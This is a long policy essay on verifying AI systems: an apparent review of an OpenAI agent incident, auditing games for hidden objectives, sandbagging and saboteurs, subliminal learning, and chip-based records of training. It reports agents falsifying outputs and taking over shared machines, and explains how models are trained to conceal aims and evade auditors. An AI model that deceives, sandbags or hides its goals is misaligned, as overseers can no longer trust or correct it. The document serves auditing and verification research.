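The effect on audits depends only partly on who is right. METR learned how OpenAI had assembled the first transcripts by asking the people who worked with them. Wang warned that colleagues would now expect to lose their jobs if they worked closely with outside groups. An employee with that fear might answer an auditor's question but not mention that a better dataset exists. Written rules, agreed before an audit starts, could set out what staff may discuss with the auditors and who decides in doubtful cases. They would protect employees from vague accusations and give the company a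 clear basis for acting against a real leak.

### Records that have to exist before an incident

The July review depended on records that OpenAI happened to have. Most of its gaps came from things that nobody had recorded, or that were recorded somewhere the agents could reach.

| Record | What METR had | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions and reasoning | Most of it, with gaps and some falsified outputs | A copy stored where agents cannot change it |
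| Time of each action | Approximate start and end times for each agent; METR estimated the rest | A time on every entry |
| Shared services that agents could write to | A copy of the board from 20 July, after agents had taken control of its machines | Regular copies from May onwards |
| Why each agent stopped | No explanation for the many that stopped together on 12 July | A log of what ended each run |
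| The main model | No access, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident | Supervised access for experiments |
| Staff decisions about alerts | Outside the review's scope | Dated notes of who knew what and what they decided |

Storing the transcripts would be cheap. If 30,000 agents each produced ten million tokens, the text would take up 1.2 terabytes at about four bytes per token, or about one and a half times as much as the weights of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Protecting a developer's most sensitive reasoning records from theft for years may well cost more than storing them.

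Commitments would have let METR verify some of what it had to take on trust. If OpenAI had combined each hour's transcripts into a Merkle tree and sent the root to an outside organisation, METR could have confirmed that nobody had edited the transcripts since then. If the tree had also included a list of every agent running at the time, METR could have drawn its own random sample from the list instead of depending on OpenAI's searches.

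A commitment would not have exposed the falsified outputs, because the agents changed them before they reached the transcript. To catch such changes, the developer needs a second record from outside the machine the agent is working on, such as a log kept by the system that receives its commands. Auditors could then compare that record with the transcript.

The lack of experiments on the restricted model is now the easiest gap to close. METR's review did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and auditors can only partly determine this from old transcripts. OpenAI sensibly restricted the model after the incident, but it says it isolated the saved versions in secure storage. As long as it keeps them, auditors could still run the necessary experiments under strict supervision.

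## Auditing a finished model for a hidden objective

METR could read what OpenAI's agents wrote as they worked. An auditor who receives only a finished model has no such record and must work out from the model itself whether training gave it an undeclared aim.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), some Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then tested whether four teams who did not know the objective could find it. Researchers call this an auditing game. Unlike in an audit of a real product, someone knows the objective and can check whether the auditors found it.

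### How the researchers hid the aim

The aim involved reward models, which many developers use in post-training. A reward model scores a language model's answers roughly as human raters would, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. These scores contain systematic errors. For example, a reward model might score Python code higher for using a naming style that most Python programmers avoid. A language model that has learned about such errors could get high scores for answers that are worse for the user.

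Anthropic's researchers trained their model to exploit these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains this training and gives other researchers a copy to practise on. Evan Hubinger, one of the original team, called the work "a multi-month, somewhat difficult project" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

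Three of the four teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and the fourth had only black-box access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first three teams found the hidden objective and the fourth did not.

One team's failure is weak evidence about black-box access, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the hidden objective can't take part again.

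### Ways to look for a hidden aim

Auditors can start by talking to the model. A model trained to keep a secret will usually deny having one when asked, so they also try to get it out of its usual role. They can write the first few words of its answer and let it continue, which is called prefilling. They can also have it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This sometimes works because the model learned to keep the secret when speaking as the assistant, and may reveal it when speaking as somebody else. Or they can drop the chat format and give the model plain text to complete.

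Auditors who have the training data can search it by meaning as well as by exact words. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model has learned about reward models can look for documents on that subject. The search depends on the developer providing the data it really used, which the auditor would have to check against a training record.

Interpretability tools work on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks these numbers down into features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. If features about flattery keep appearing while the model discusses the weather, the auditor can investigate why. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Auditors can also use steering, which adds a pattern to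 the audited model's activations to push it towards a trait such as honesty, and see how its answers change.

AI agents can use all these tools, and researchers can run them repeatedly without spoiling the game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a follow-up at Anthropic, an agent solved the original game in 13% of its runs. It tended to stick with an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs at 13% would have a 43% chance of including a correct answer, so combining the findings of a larger pool probably failed to pick out some correct answers.

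Interpretability tools and the data search were key to these successes, which supports the idea that fuller access gave some human teams an advantage. However, the success rates may be inflated because the researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it.

### A larger set of test models

Auditors' results on a single planted aim are weak evidence of how they would do on others. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model defers to users even when they are wrong, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

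Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made the 56 models by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training concealment. To plant a behaviour, they trained a model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or those examples plus a penalty for confessing.

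The tougher training made the models better at concealment, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' own summary. Confessions fell from about 51% of tests to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for those trained on conversations.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

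| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper improved the results because the agent used its tools badly without it. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Honesty steering made the results worse because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

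Interpretability tools helped with the easier models, raising the agent's average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the milder concealment. The tools made the agent slightly worse on models with the tougher concealment. The hardest models were trained on conversations and had the tougher concealment. The average success rate across tools on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

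The detection rates behind these averages varied widely between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent detected a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. In one group of models, it identified scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. That rose to 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but text completion with a helper reached 15 without access to the model's internals.

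A behavioural tool helped to expose the model that favoured Anthropic's staff, though no interpretability tool did. When the agent made the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

The success rates are somewhat inflated because the agent had ten guesses and every model did have a hidden behavior to find. But they may also understate what a stronger agent could achieve. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest auditor available even when they published.

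### What fuller access is worth

The 2025 experiment makes fuller access look decisive, while AuditBench's best tools work without weights. Two differences help reconcile these results. AuditBench did not give its agent the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier experiment. Its best tools also require more than an ordinary chat window, which normally doesn't let users write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format.

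The European Commission has the power to request access to a model through an API, but an API that only returned chat replies would rule out the three tools that worked best. An auditor should therefore ask for prefilling and plain text completion, which a developer can allow without handing over its weights. Access to the training data is more sensitive, but nothing in AuditBench suggests that auditors can do without it.

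Access to a model doesn't help an auditor who can't tell whether it has a hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) worked with the UK AI Security Institute to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test, for example to seem too weak to be dangerous. One team built five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless, and another team had to work out which were which.

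After 160 person-hours with the models, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly identified all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, in which they were also allowed to train the models, they had two of five correct, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin for each model.

Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was unreliable for detecting sandbagging. But an evaluator who mainly wants to know how capable a model is could train it briefly on the task and then measure its performance, without deciding whether it had been sandbagging. This requires access to the weights or a service that lets outsiders train the model.

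### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Auditing games are a good guide to real audits only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that they are. They trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

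Interpretability tools found the quirk much more easily with some training methods than with others. Most test models get their quirk in a separate round of training at the end. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary post-training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, and this often made it harder to find. The quirk was usually much harder still to find in models that had learned it from another model's answers.

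The models had only about a billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems. But the problem applies to AuditBench too, since its models also got their behaviours through separate training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation between measures of a test model's realism and the results of auditing it, but does not show causation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it remains unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

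### Tracing a model's origin

A finished model can give much firmer evidence about a narrower question, whether it descends from another model. Suppose a company says it trained its model from scratch, but another developer suspects the company took an existing model and trained it a little further. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) gives a way to test this using the order of the training data.

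Language models memorise some of their training data, and they retain data from late in training slightly better than data from early in training. Developers normally shuffle the data into a random order. An unrelated model should be no better at predicting the later documents in that order than the earlier ones, even if it trained on the same documents.

The first developer takes a random sample of *n* passages from its training data and notes when its own model saw each one. It then measures how probable the suspect model finds each passage. Finally, it ranks the passages by time and by probability and calculates the correlation ρ between the two rankings. If the models are unrelated, the quantity

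*t* = ρ√((*n* − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

will rarely be far above zero, and standard tables show how rarely.

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With a correlation of 0.01 and 10,000 passages, *t* is about 1, which unrelated models would reach or exceed about 16% of the time. With a million passages, *t* is about 10, and the chance that unrelated models would reach or exceed it is less than one in 10²³. Some passages are easier than others for any model to predict, and correcting for this with a third, unrelated model reduces the number of queries needed about tenfold.

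Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 models that other people had made by further training models from two openly documented families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less. Three of the exceptions had become much worse at predicting text than the models they came from. The test also works if the suspect model returns only text, without probabilities.

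It also exposed an apparent error in a published model's documentation. One version of Pythia was supposed to have been trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but its predictions followed the order of the dataset that still contained them. The probability of such a match arising by chance was about one in 10⁶⁰. Researchers had been using the model to study how training works. Finding the error did not require repeating the training.

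If the developer cannot access the suspect model, it can test text that the model may have written. One version of this test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another can work with a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat the last part of its own training run several times with the data in different orders, which would be expensive for a large model.

All versions require the order of the first model's training data, which most developers keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of it, such as the order in which the model saw Wikipedia articles. The verifier must also be sure that the order is genuine. A dishonest developer could measure how probable a rival's model finds a set of documents, sort them by probability, and present the list as its own training order, which would produce an almost perfect correlation. Developers could prevent this by publishing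 a commitment to the order before the rival's model existed.

A weak correlation doesn't prove that a model is original, because enough further training can hide its connection to another model. Even when a strong correlation shows the connection, it doesn't show what the second developer added, so a model of known origin could still have acquired a hidden objective later.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

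Searching the training data can reveal a hidden objective only if the data contains recognizable signs of it. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait.

The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format. They then train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal.

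In one such experiment, reported in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. The figure was 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, and 91.1% after training on numbers from the cat-loving teacher. Training on lists of numbers had no such effect by itself, so the change came from the particular teacher.

An auditor reading the lists would see only numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a wider class of such transfers, in which human readers and AI judges find at most a slight trace of the trait in the data. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images and reports that the effect grows with the amount of data from the teacher.

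Subliminal learning is also surprisingly fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, mostly trained their students with LoRA, which uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when this set was of moderate size, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models with the usual method, and none for more complicated ideas such as "AI is superior to humans". It also presents a stronger method, so these limits may not last.

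Most of the evidence therefore concerns simple preferences and one kind of training that takes little compute. The effect also appeared reliably in the original experiments on OpenAI models trained through the company's own service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them. It is too early to assume that the effect is either common in or absent from the training of large commercial models.

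The fragility can also make a hidden preference harder for auditors to detect. Nief and colleagues tried to pass on a preference for wolves, which the original model named in 8.9% of its answers. In one setup, the trained student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the conversation began with the same standard instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure fell to 12.9%, so an auditor who tested only that version would probably have noticed nothing unusual.

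Developers often train models on other models' answers, so an auditor needs to know which model produced the data as well as what the data contains. A developer could easily record this at the time, but it would be very hard to reconstruct later from a folder of numbers.

### Is it enough to find the likely faults?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant some hidden behaviour that no efficient test will detect, so better tools will not remove every limit on testing.

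This does not mean that any model in use contains such a backdoor. Most developers do not want to plant one, and nobody is deliberately hiding a fault that arose by accident. So an audit arguably only has to find the faults a model is likely to have.

Anthropic has some evidence that this more modest aim is achievable. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent tested these models and two harmless ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts per model. A human auditor then used the agent's results to classify all five correctly within two hours.

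The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but this evidence was hard to spot among thousands of other transcripts. The human found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. He was one of the experiment's authors and does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so a less experienced auditor might have done worse.

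Taylor and colleagues concede that their sandbaggers may have been harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident, because a team built them to fool the auditors. This also supports the modest view. But a model could also learn, without anyone intending it, to behave well whenever it recognises a test. Treutlein and colleagues did not test for this and list it as a problem for future work.

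The value of a clean result depends on how often the audit detects hidden behaviours that are present. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never flags a model that has none. If the audit detects 58% of hidden behaviours, the rate for AuditBench's best tool, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If it detects 22%, the average for AuditBench's hardest group, the chance falls only to 8%. Repeating the audit helps less than one might expect, because an agent whose prompts never mention regulation may miss the same behaviour every time.

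Even the smaller reduction may justify an audit for a regulator dealing with a reasonably honest company, especially as the audit may find other faults. An audit may be less useful to a state that suspects a rival of planting a backdoor, because the rival can study the same published tools and train its model against them before handing it over.

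## Chips that record or sign what they ran

Someone who tests a finished model has to infer from its behaviour what happened in training. The chips that trained the model held its weights throughout, so a verifier could compare a record made by those chips with the developer's account. In 2023 Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to get such a record, and much of the later verification work builds on his proposal.

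"What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?", a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way for governments to confirm that nobody has used a large number of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules, even if the suspect is another government with skilled hackers. Chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights held in their memory, and the developer keeps a training transcript that must account for every fingerprint. Governments also track chip sales so that no large stock of chips escapes inspection.

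### Saving the weights at random moments

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training cluster holds a piece of the weights and updates it at every step. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) occasionally pauses the chip, copies its piece of the weights to the developer's storage and hashes the copy. The firmware then either stores the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip cannot resume until the server confirms receipt.

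The hash serves as a commitment, so the verifier can ask to see the weights later and never has to store them.

The snapshots have to come at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each one. Shavit's examples assume that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips, like the one Meta used for Llama 3, would take about 1,600 snapshots a day, or one every 53 seconds. Chips in a training run work in step, so all of them may have to wait while one takes its snapshot. If each pause lasted a second, the cluster would lose about 2% of its time.

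Firmware can already restrict how people use a chip. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has used it to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Recording weights is harder because the firmware has to locate them in memory, and different training programs store them in different places.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish it from training. He therefore accepted that some chips would have to be exempt until someone found such a way. This is a serious gap, because the scheme can then show only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the developer lets the verifier monitor.

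### A transcript that explains every fingerprint

One piece of a model's weights reveals almost nothing about how the model was trained, so the developer must supply a training transcript for every snapshot of the weights. The verifier tests whether that transcript would have led to those weights, mainly by replaying short stretches of it. This test works because a run's data, settings and random seed determine the numbers on each chip almost exactly, and an unrelated run has practically no chance of producing the same ones. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can use it to check the computing power, data and methods against the rules.

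A developer might pass off a long run as many short ones, each small enough to be legal. It would claim that every short run began with fresh random weights, when it actually began where the previous one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring developers to use a known program to generate their starting weights from a short seed. The verifier can run the same program and check that the weights match, and no short seed will produce weights that are already trained.

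The firmware could also log a commitment to the data and settings when the run begins. At that point the developer doesn't know what weights the run will produce or when the chips will take their snapshots, so it cannot prepare a false transcript that leads to those weights. Committing to the data in advance is difficult for reinforcement learning, where much of the data does not exist until the model starts to act.

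The developer must also keep transcripts of small runs, because a piece of a small model's weights can look just like a piece of a large one's. The checkpoints in each transcript may take up terabytes, and the developer must store them until an inspector has looked at them.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspector checks a chip's serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Developers who do not want inspectors in their data centres could remove any storage that holds sensitive data and then send the chips to a neutral site.

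Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. A verifier wants to work out how many chips to inspect to catch a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is close to the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. One chip does 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run needs about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips working for a year.

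A randomly chosen chip has a 0.314% chance of being one of the 314. It must also have taken a snapshot during the run. At an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%. Each inspection therefore has a probability of

*q* = 0.00314 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00298

of finding evidence. To catch the run with 90% probability, the verifier needs *n* inspections such that (1 − *q*)ⁿ is no more than 0.1, which gives

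*n* = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 771.

That is about 64 inspections a month, and over the year they cover less than 1% of the developer's chips.

Training faster would not help the developer avoid detection. To finish in a month, it would need about 3,800 chips, and that month's 64 inspections would still have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5%.

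A snapshot from early in a run does not prove that the run reached the limit, because the developer could have stopped training before then. The 90% figure therefore applies to runs that reach twice the limit. A verifier who wants the same chance of catching a run that just reaches the limit must plan for a run half the size, which takes about twice as many inspections.

The table gives Shavit's results for two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and for two larger models whose requirements he took from projections.

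| Training run | Operations | Chips needed for one year | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Model with 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures assume chips always run at full speed. Meta's chips ran at about 40% of that speed when training Llama 3, so a real run would need more chips and be easier to find.

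Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor chips worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

Today's largest runs would be much easier to catch. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million chip-hours, or about 28,000 chips working for a year. By the same formula, about 860 inspections a year, less than one inspector's annual workload, would have a 90% chance of catching a run of that size among 10 million chips. But this works only if all 10 million chips are on the inspectors' list and take snapshots.

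### Keeping track of the chips

Keeping such a list is possible because few factories can make advanced chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023. He proposes that an international consortium count the chips at these factories, follow them through cutting and packaging, and enter each final owner in a directory. If a batch disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Random inspections would check the directory, because an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not show it to the inspectors.

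*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points to an even narrower bottleneck in the supply of the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture.

Each chip needs an identity that nobody can transfer to another chip. This could be a secret key inside the chip, or a pattern of glitter glued to the outside that inspectors photograph and compare on later visits.

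A chip with a secret key could also show roughly where it is by answering messages from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting this key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

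Chips already sold are a harder problem because many older ones lack the security features the scheme needs, and governments may be unable to find them all. Shavit acknowledges that these chips limit how small a run the scheme can detect, although they should matter less as newer chips get faster. Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to a study cited by Harack and colleagues. A run the size of Grok 4's needs 28,000 chips, less than 1% of that number, so for now even runs that large may go undetected.

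### What has been built since 2023

No chip on the market takes the snapshots Shavit described. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, still rates the method as needing research and development. Harack and colleagues call the snapshot hardware speculative and largely set the scheme aside, although it was the main inspiration for their own work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that most hardware does not yet support full on-chip governance.

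The most useful existing component is attestation, which cloud companies use to reassure customers who do not want to trust the provider with their data.

### How a chip signs what it loaded

Attestation starts when a machine is switched on. The machine hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware. A protected component then hashes the result together with its existing record to produce a new record. Changing any piece of software, or the order in which the pieces load, therefore changes the final record.

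To check the machine, a verifier sends it a random number. The protected component signs this number and its record with a private key that is meant never to leave the hardware. The verifier checks the signature using a public key that the manufacturer vouches for, then compares the record with the value the approved software should produce. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an answer from when the machine ran different software.

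A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area in which programs can run. It encrypts its memory, and the hardware is designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. A developer and a verifier can agree on a program, each send it encrypted data, and receive only the result. According to Harack and colleagues, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips both support enclaves, and Nvidia advertises that Blackwell can run them across large clusters at close to normal speed.

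An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is sound. A flawed program can also carry a valid signature, so both sides must review the program first. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker who compromises the training environment can obtain valid records for a poisoned run.

### AICert: tying a model to its training

Aguirre and Millet describe a working example, AICert, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, built with the company Mithril Security. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. The TPM records the machine's software, then links the hashes of the training code, the data and the resulting weights in a signed certificate.

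A verifier needs a copy of the declared dataset to check it against the certificate. Without one, the verifier learns only that the developer used some dataset with that hash.

The TPM records what the machine loaded. It does not observe the calculations on the AI chips, so the verifier has to work out from the code what the chips did.

AICert would certify a dataset containing a backdoor like any other, so a verifier could not use it to confirm that training introduced no backdoor. Aguirre and Millet say a verifier could, though they acknowledge elsewhere that AICert does not yet detect poisoned data. The verifier also has to trust Microsoft, because AICert runs on Microsoft's cloud and uses a virtual TPM, which is software that does the job of the physical component. Aguirre and Millet nonetheless present the method as removing the need for a trusted third party.

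AICert was a proof of concept. It covered only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and worked only with data publicly available online. No outsider had audited it when it was released in July 2024. Aguirre and Millet give no figure for how much it slows training.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a later system, in which the developer sends the model, data and settings to a platform that does the training and signs the record. This makes it harder for the developer to interfere, but the system supports only classification and regression on images and tabular data. Neither project approaches the scale of a run on thousands of chips, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* says that hardware-based attestation does not yet exist at that scale. It suggests using ordinary hashes for steps that anyone can repeat exactly, such as preparing the data, and attestation only for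 the training itself.

Even at full scale, certificates of this kind would not reveal undeclared training runs, which Shavit wanted to detect. A developer could obtain a flawless certificate for one run and train another model on other machines. Shavit's scheme covers undeclared runs because the chips take snapshots whether or not the developer wants a record.

### Attestable audits

Attestation can also help when a developer shows auditors one model and gives the public another. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that links a test result to the model people later use.

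The auditor first agrees on the test with a regulator. The developer loads its encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's material. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test. This statement goes into a public log.

To put the model into service, the developer loads it into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the hash in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signature linking it to the user's prompt, the model and the test result. A user who gets a dangerous answer can therefore show a regulator that it came from the audited model.

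Schnabl and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Their Amazon enclaves ran on ordinary processors and had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed it by storing each weight in four bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared the cost with that of other setups.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a general-knowledge test |
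|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. Running the model without a GPU raised the cost much more. Schnabl and colleagues report an overall overhead of 21.7 times compared with a GPU, but by their own prices that figure is for an ordinary processor with no enclave. With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of a GPU.

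At these speeds, an audit that needed ten million tokens would take one enclave about nine weeks and cost $580. The GPU would finish in 14 hours for $12. A large developer would hardly notice the cost, but nine weeks is a long time when companies release models so often. A frontier model would also be far too big for such an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with a built-in enclave could reduce the overhead to about fivefold, but they have not tested one.

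Schnabl and colleagues propose that a developer could have a compressed model audited and then release the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from it. The two models gave toxic answers at similar rates, 2.4% and 2.6%, but their scores on a general knowledge test differed by 7.5 percentage points. The signed statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the two behave alike. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour should insist on testing the full model.

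Customers of the big cloud companies cannot yet get this kind of assurance for many of the models they use. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon both sell enclaves, but that neither offers attested answers through its main AI model service (Vertex AI and Bedrock, respectively).

### Who can check the chip itself?

These records and signatures depend on chips with tens of billions of transistors, which nobody can fully inspect without destroying them. The verifier can trust the chips' maker, destroy a sample of chips to inspect them, or compare results from several devices.

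Trusting the maker is the easiest option, and may be enough for a national regulator dealing with a company that buys its chips from someone else. The maker has a reputation to protect and little to gain from helping one customer cheat. Trusting the maker is much harder between states, because a government could pressure a chip company in its own country. Shavit raises the possibility of a chipmaker and a developer colluding to create firmware with a secret way to turn off the logging.

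Publishing the design of the security component would help, because outsiders could then search it for backdoors. Google's OpenTitan project has published its design, and in 2022 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to build another open design, Caliptra, into their chips. Even with an open design, someone still has to show that the factory built the chip to match it.

Destroying a sample of chips could help reveal tampering. The verifier would choose chips at random from a delivery before anyone installs them, strip them down layer by layer and compare the circuits with the design. If the maker had put the same backdoor in every chip, examining one would be enough, provided the examiner recognised the backdoor. If only 1% of chips were altered, a sample of 300 would probably include one of them, but if one in 10,000 were altered, the chance would be only 3%.

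Whether that matters depends on what one altered chip can do. To hide a large training run from Shavit's inspectors, a developer would need to alter hundreds or thousands of chips. But Harack and colleagues point out that if a group of chips shares unencrypted data, one altered chip in the group might be enough to steal it. They also doubt that anyone could reconstruct the full design of an advanced chip this way, and doing it 300 times would be harder still.

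Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that the verifier does not have to trust any single maker and each party can choose which result to believe. This makes the result more reliable but increases the risk of a leak. If each of three makers had a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that all three were compromised would be 0.1%. But the chance that at least one was would be 27%, and a single compromised enclave could leak the model or the secret test questions.

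The comparison is also harder to judge for AI training than for a task like hashing a file, where any two devices working correctly must get exactly the same answer. AI chips from different makers may get slightly different results from the same training step, even when they are working correctly, because they round in a different order. The verifier therefore has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

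### After the chip is installed

Researchers with physical access to commercial secure hardware have broken its protections. This is a more serious problem for verifying AI training than for protecting cloud customers from snooping staff, because a developer can keep its own chips for years in a building it controls. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the enclaves on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

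Shavit expected this, so his scheme includes inspections instead of relying on the chips to report over the internet. Most physical attacks damage the chip, and he thinks an inspector would very probably see the damage, especially if the packaging were designed to show it. As at Rokkasho, the inspector would look for signs that someone had opened a sealed object since the last visit.

Between visits, the verifier could send each chip a coded challenge every few seconds. A chip that someone had taken away to alter would stop responding. But AI chips often break down, as Meta found when training Llama 3, so a missing response alone would be weak evidence of cheating. Harack and colleagues would combine these challenges with other monitoring, such as cameras or records of electricity use. A developer who had already copied the chip's key could still answer the challenges from another device.

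### Building a separate device for verification

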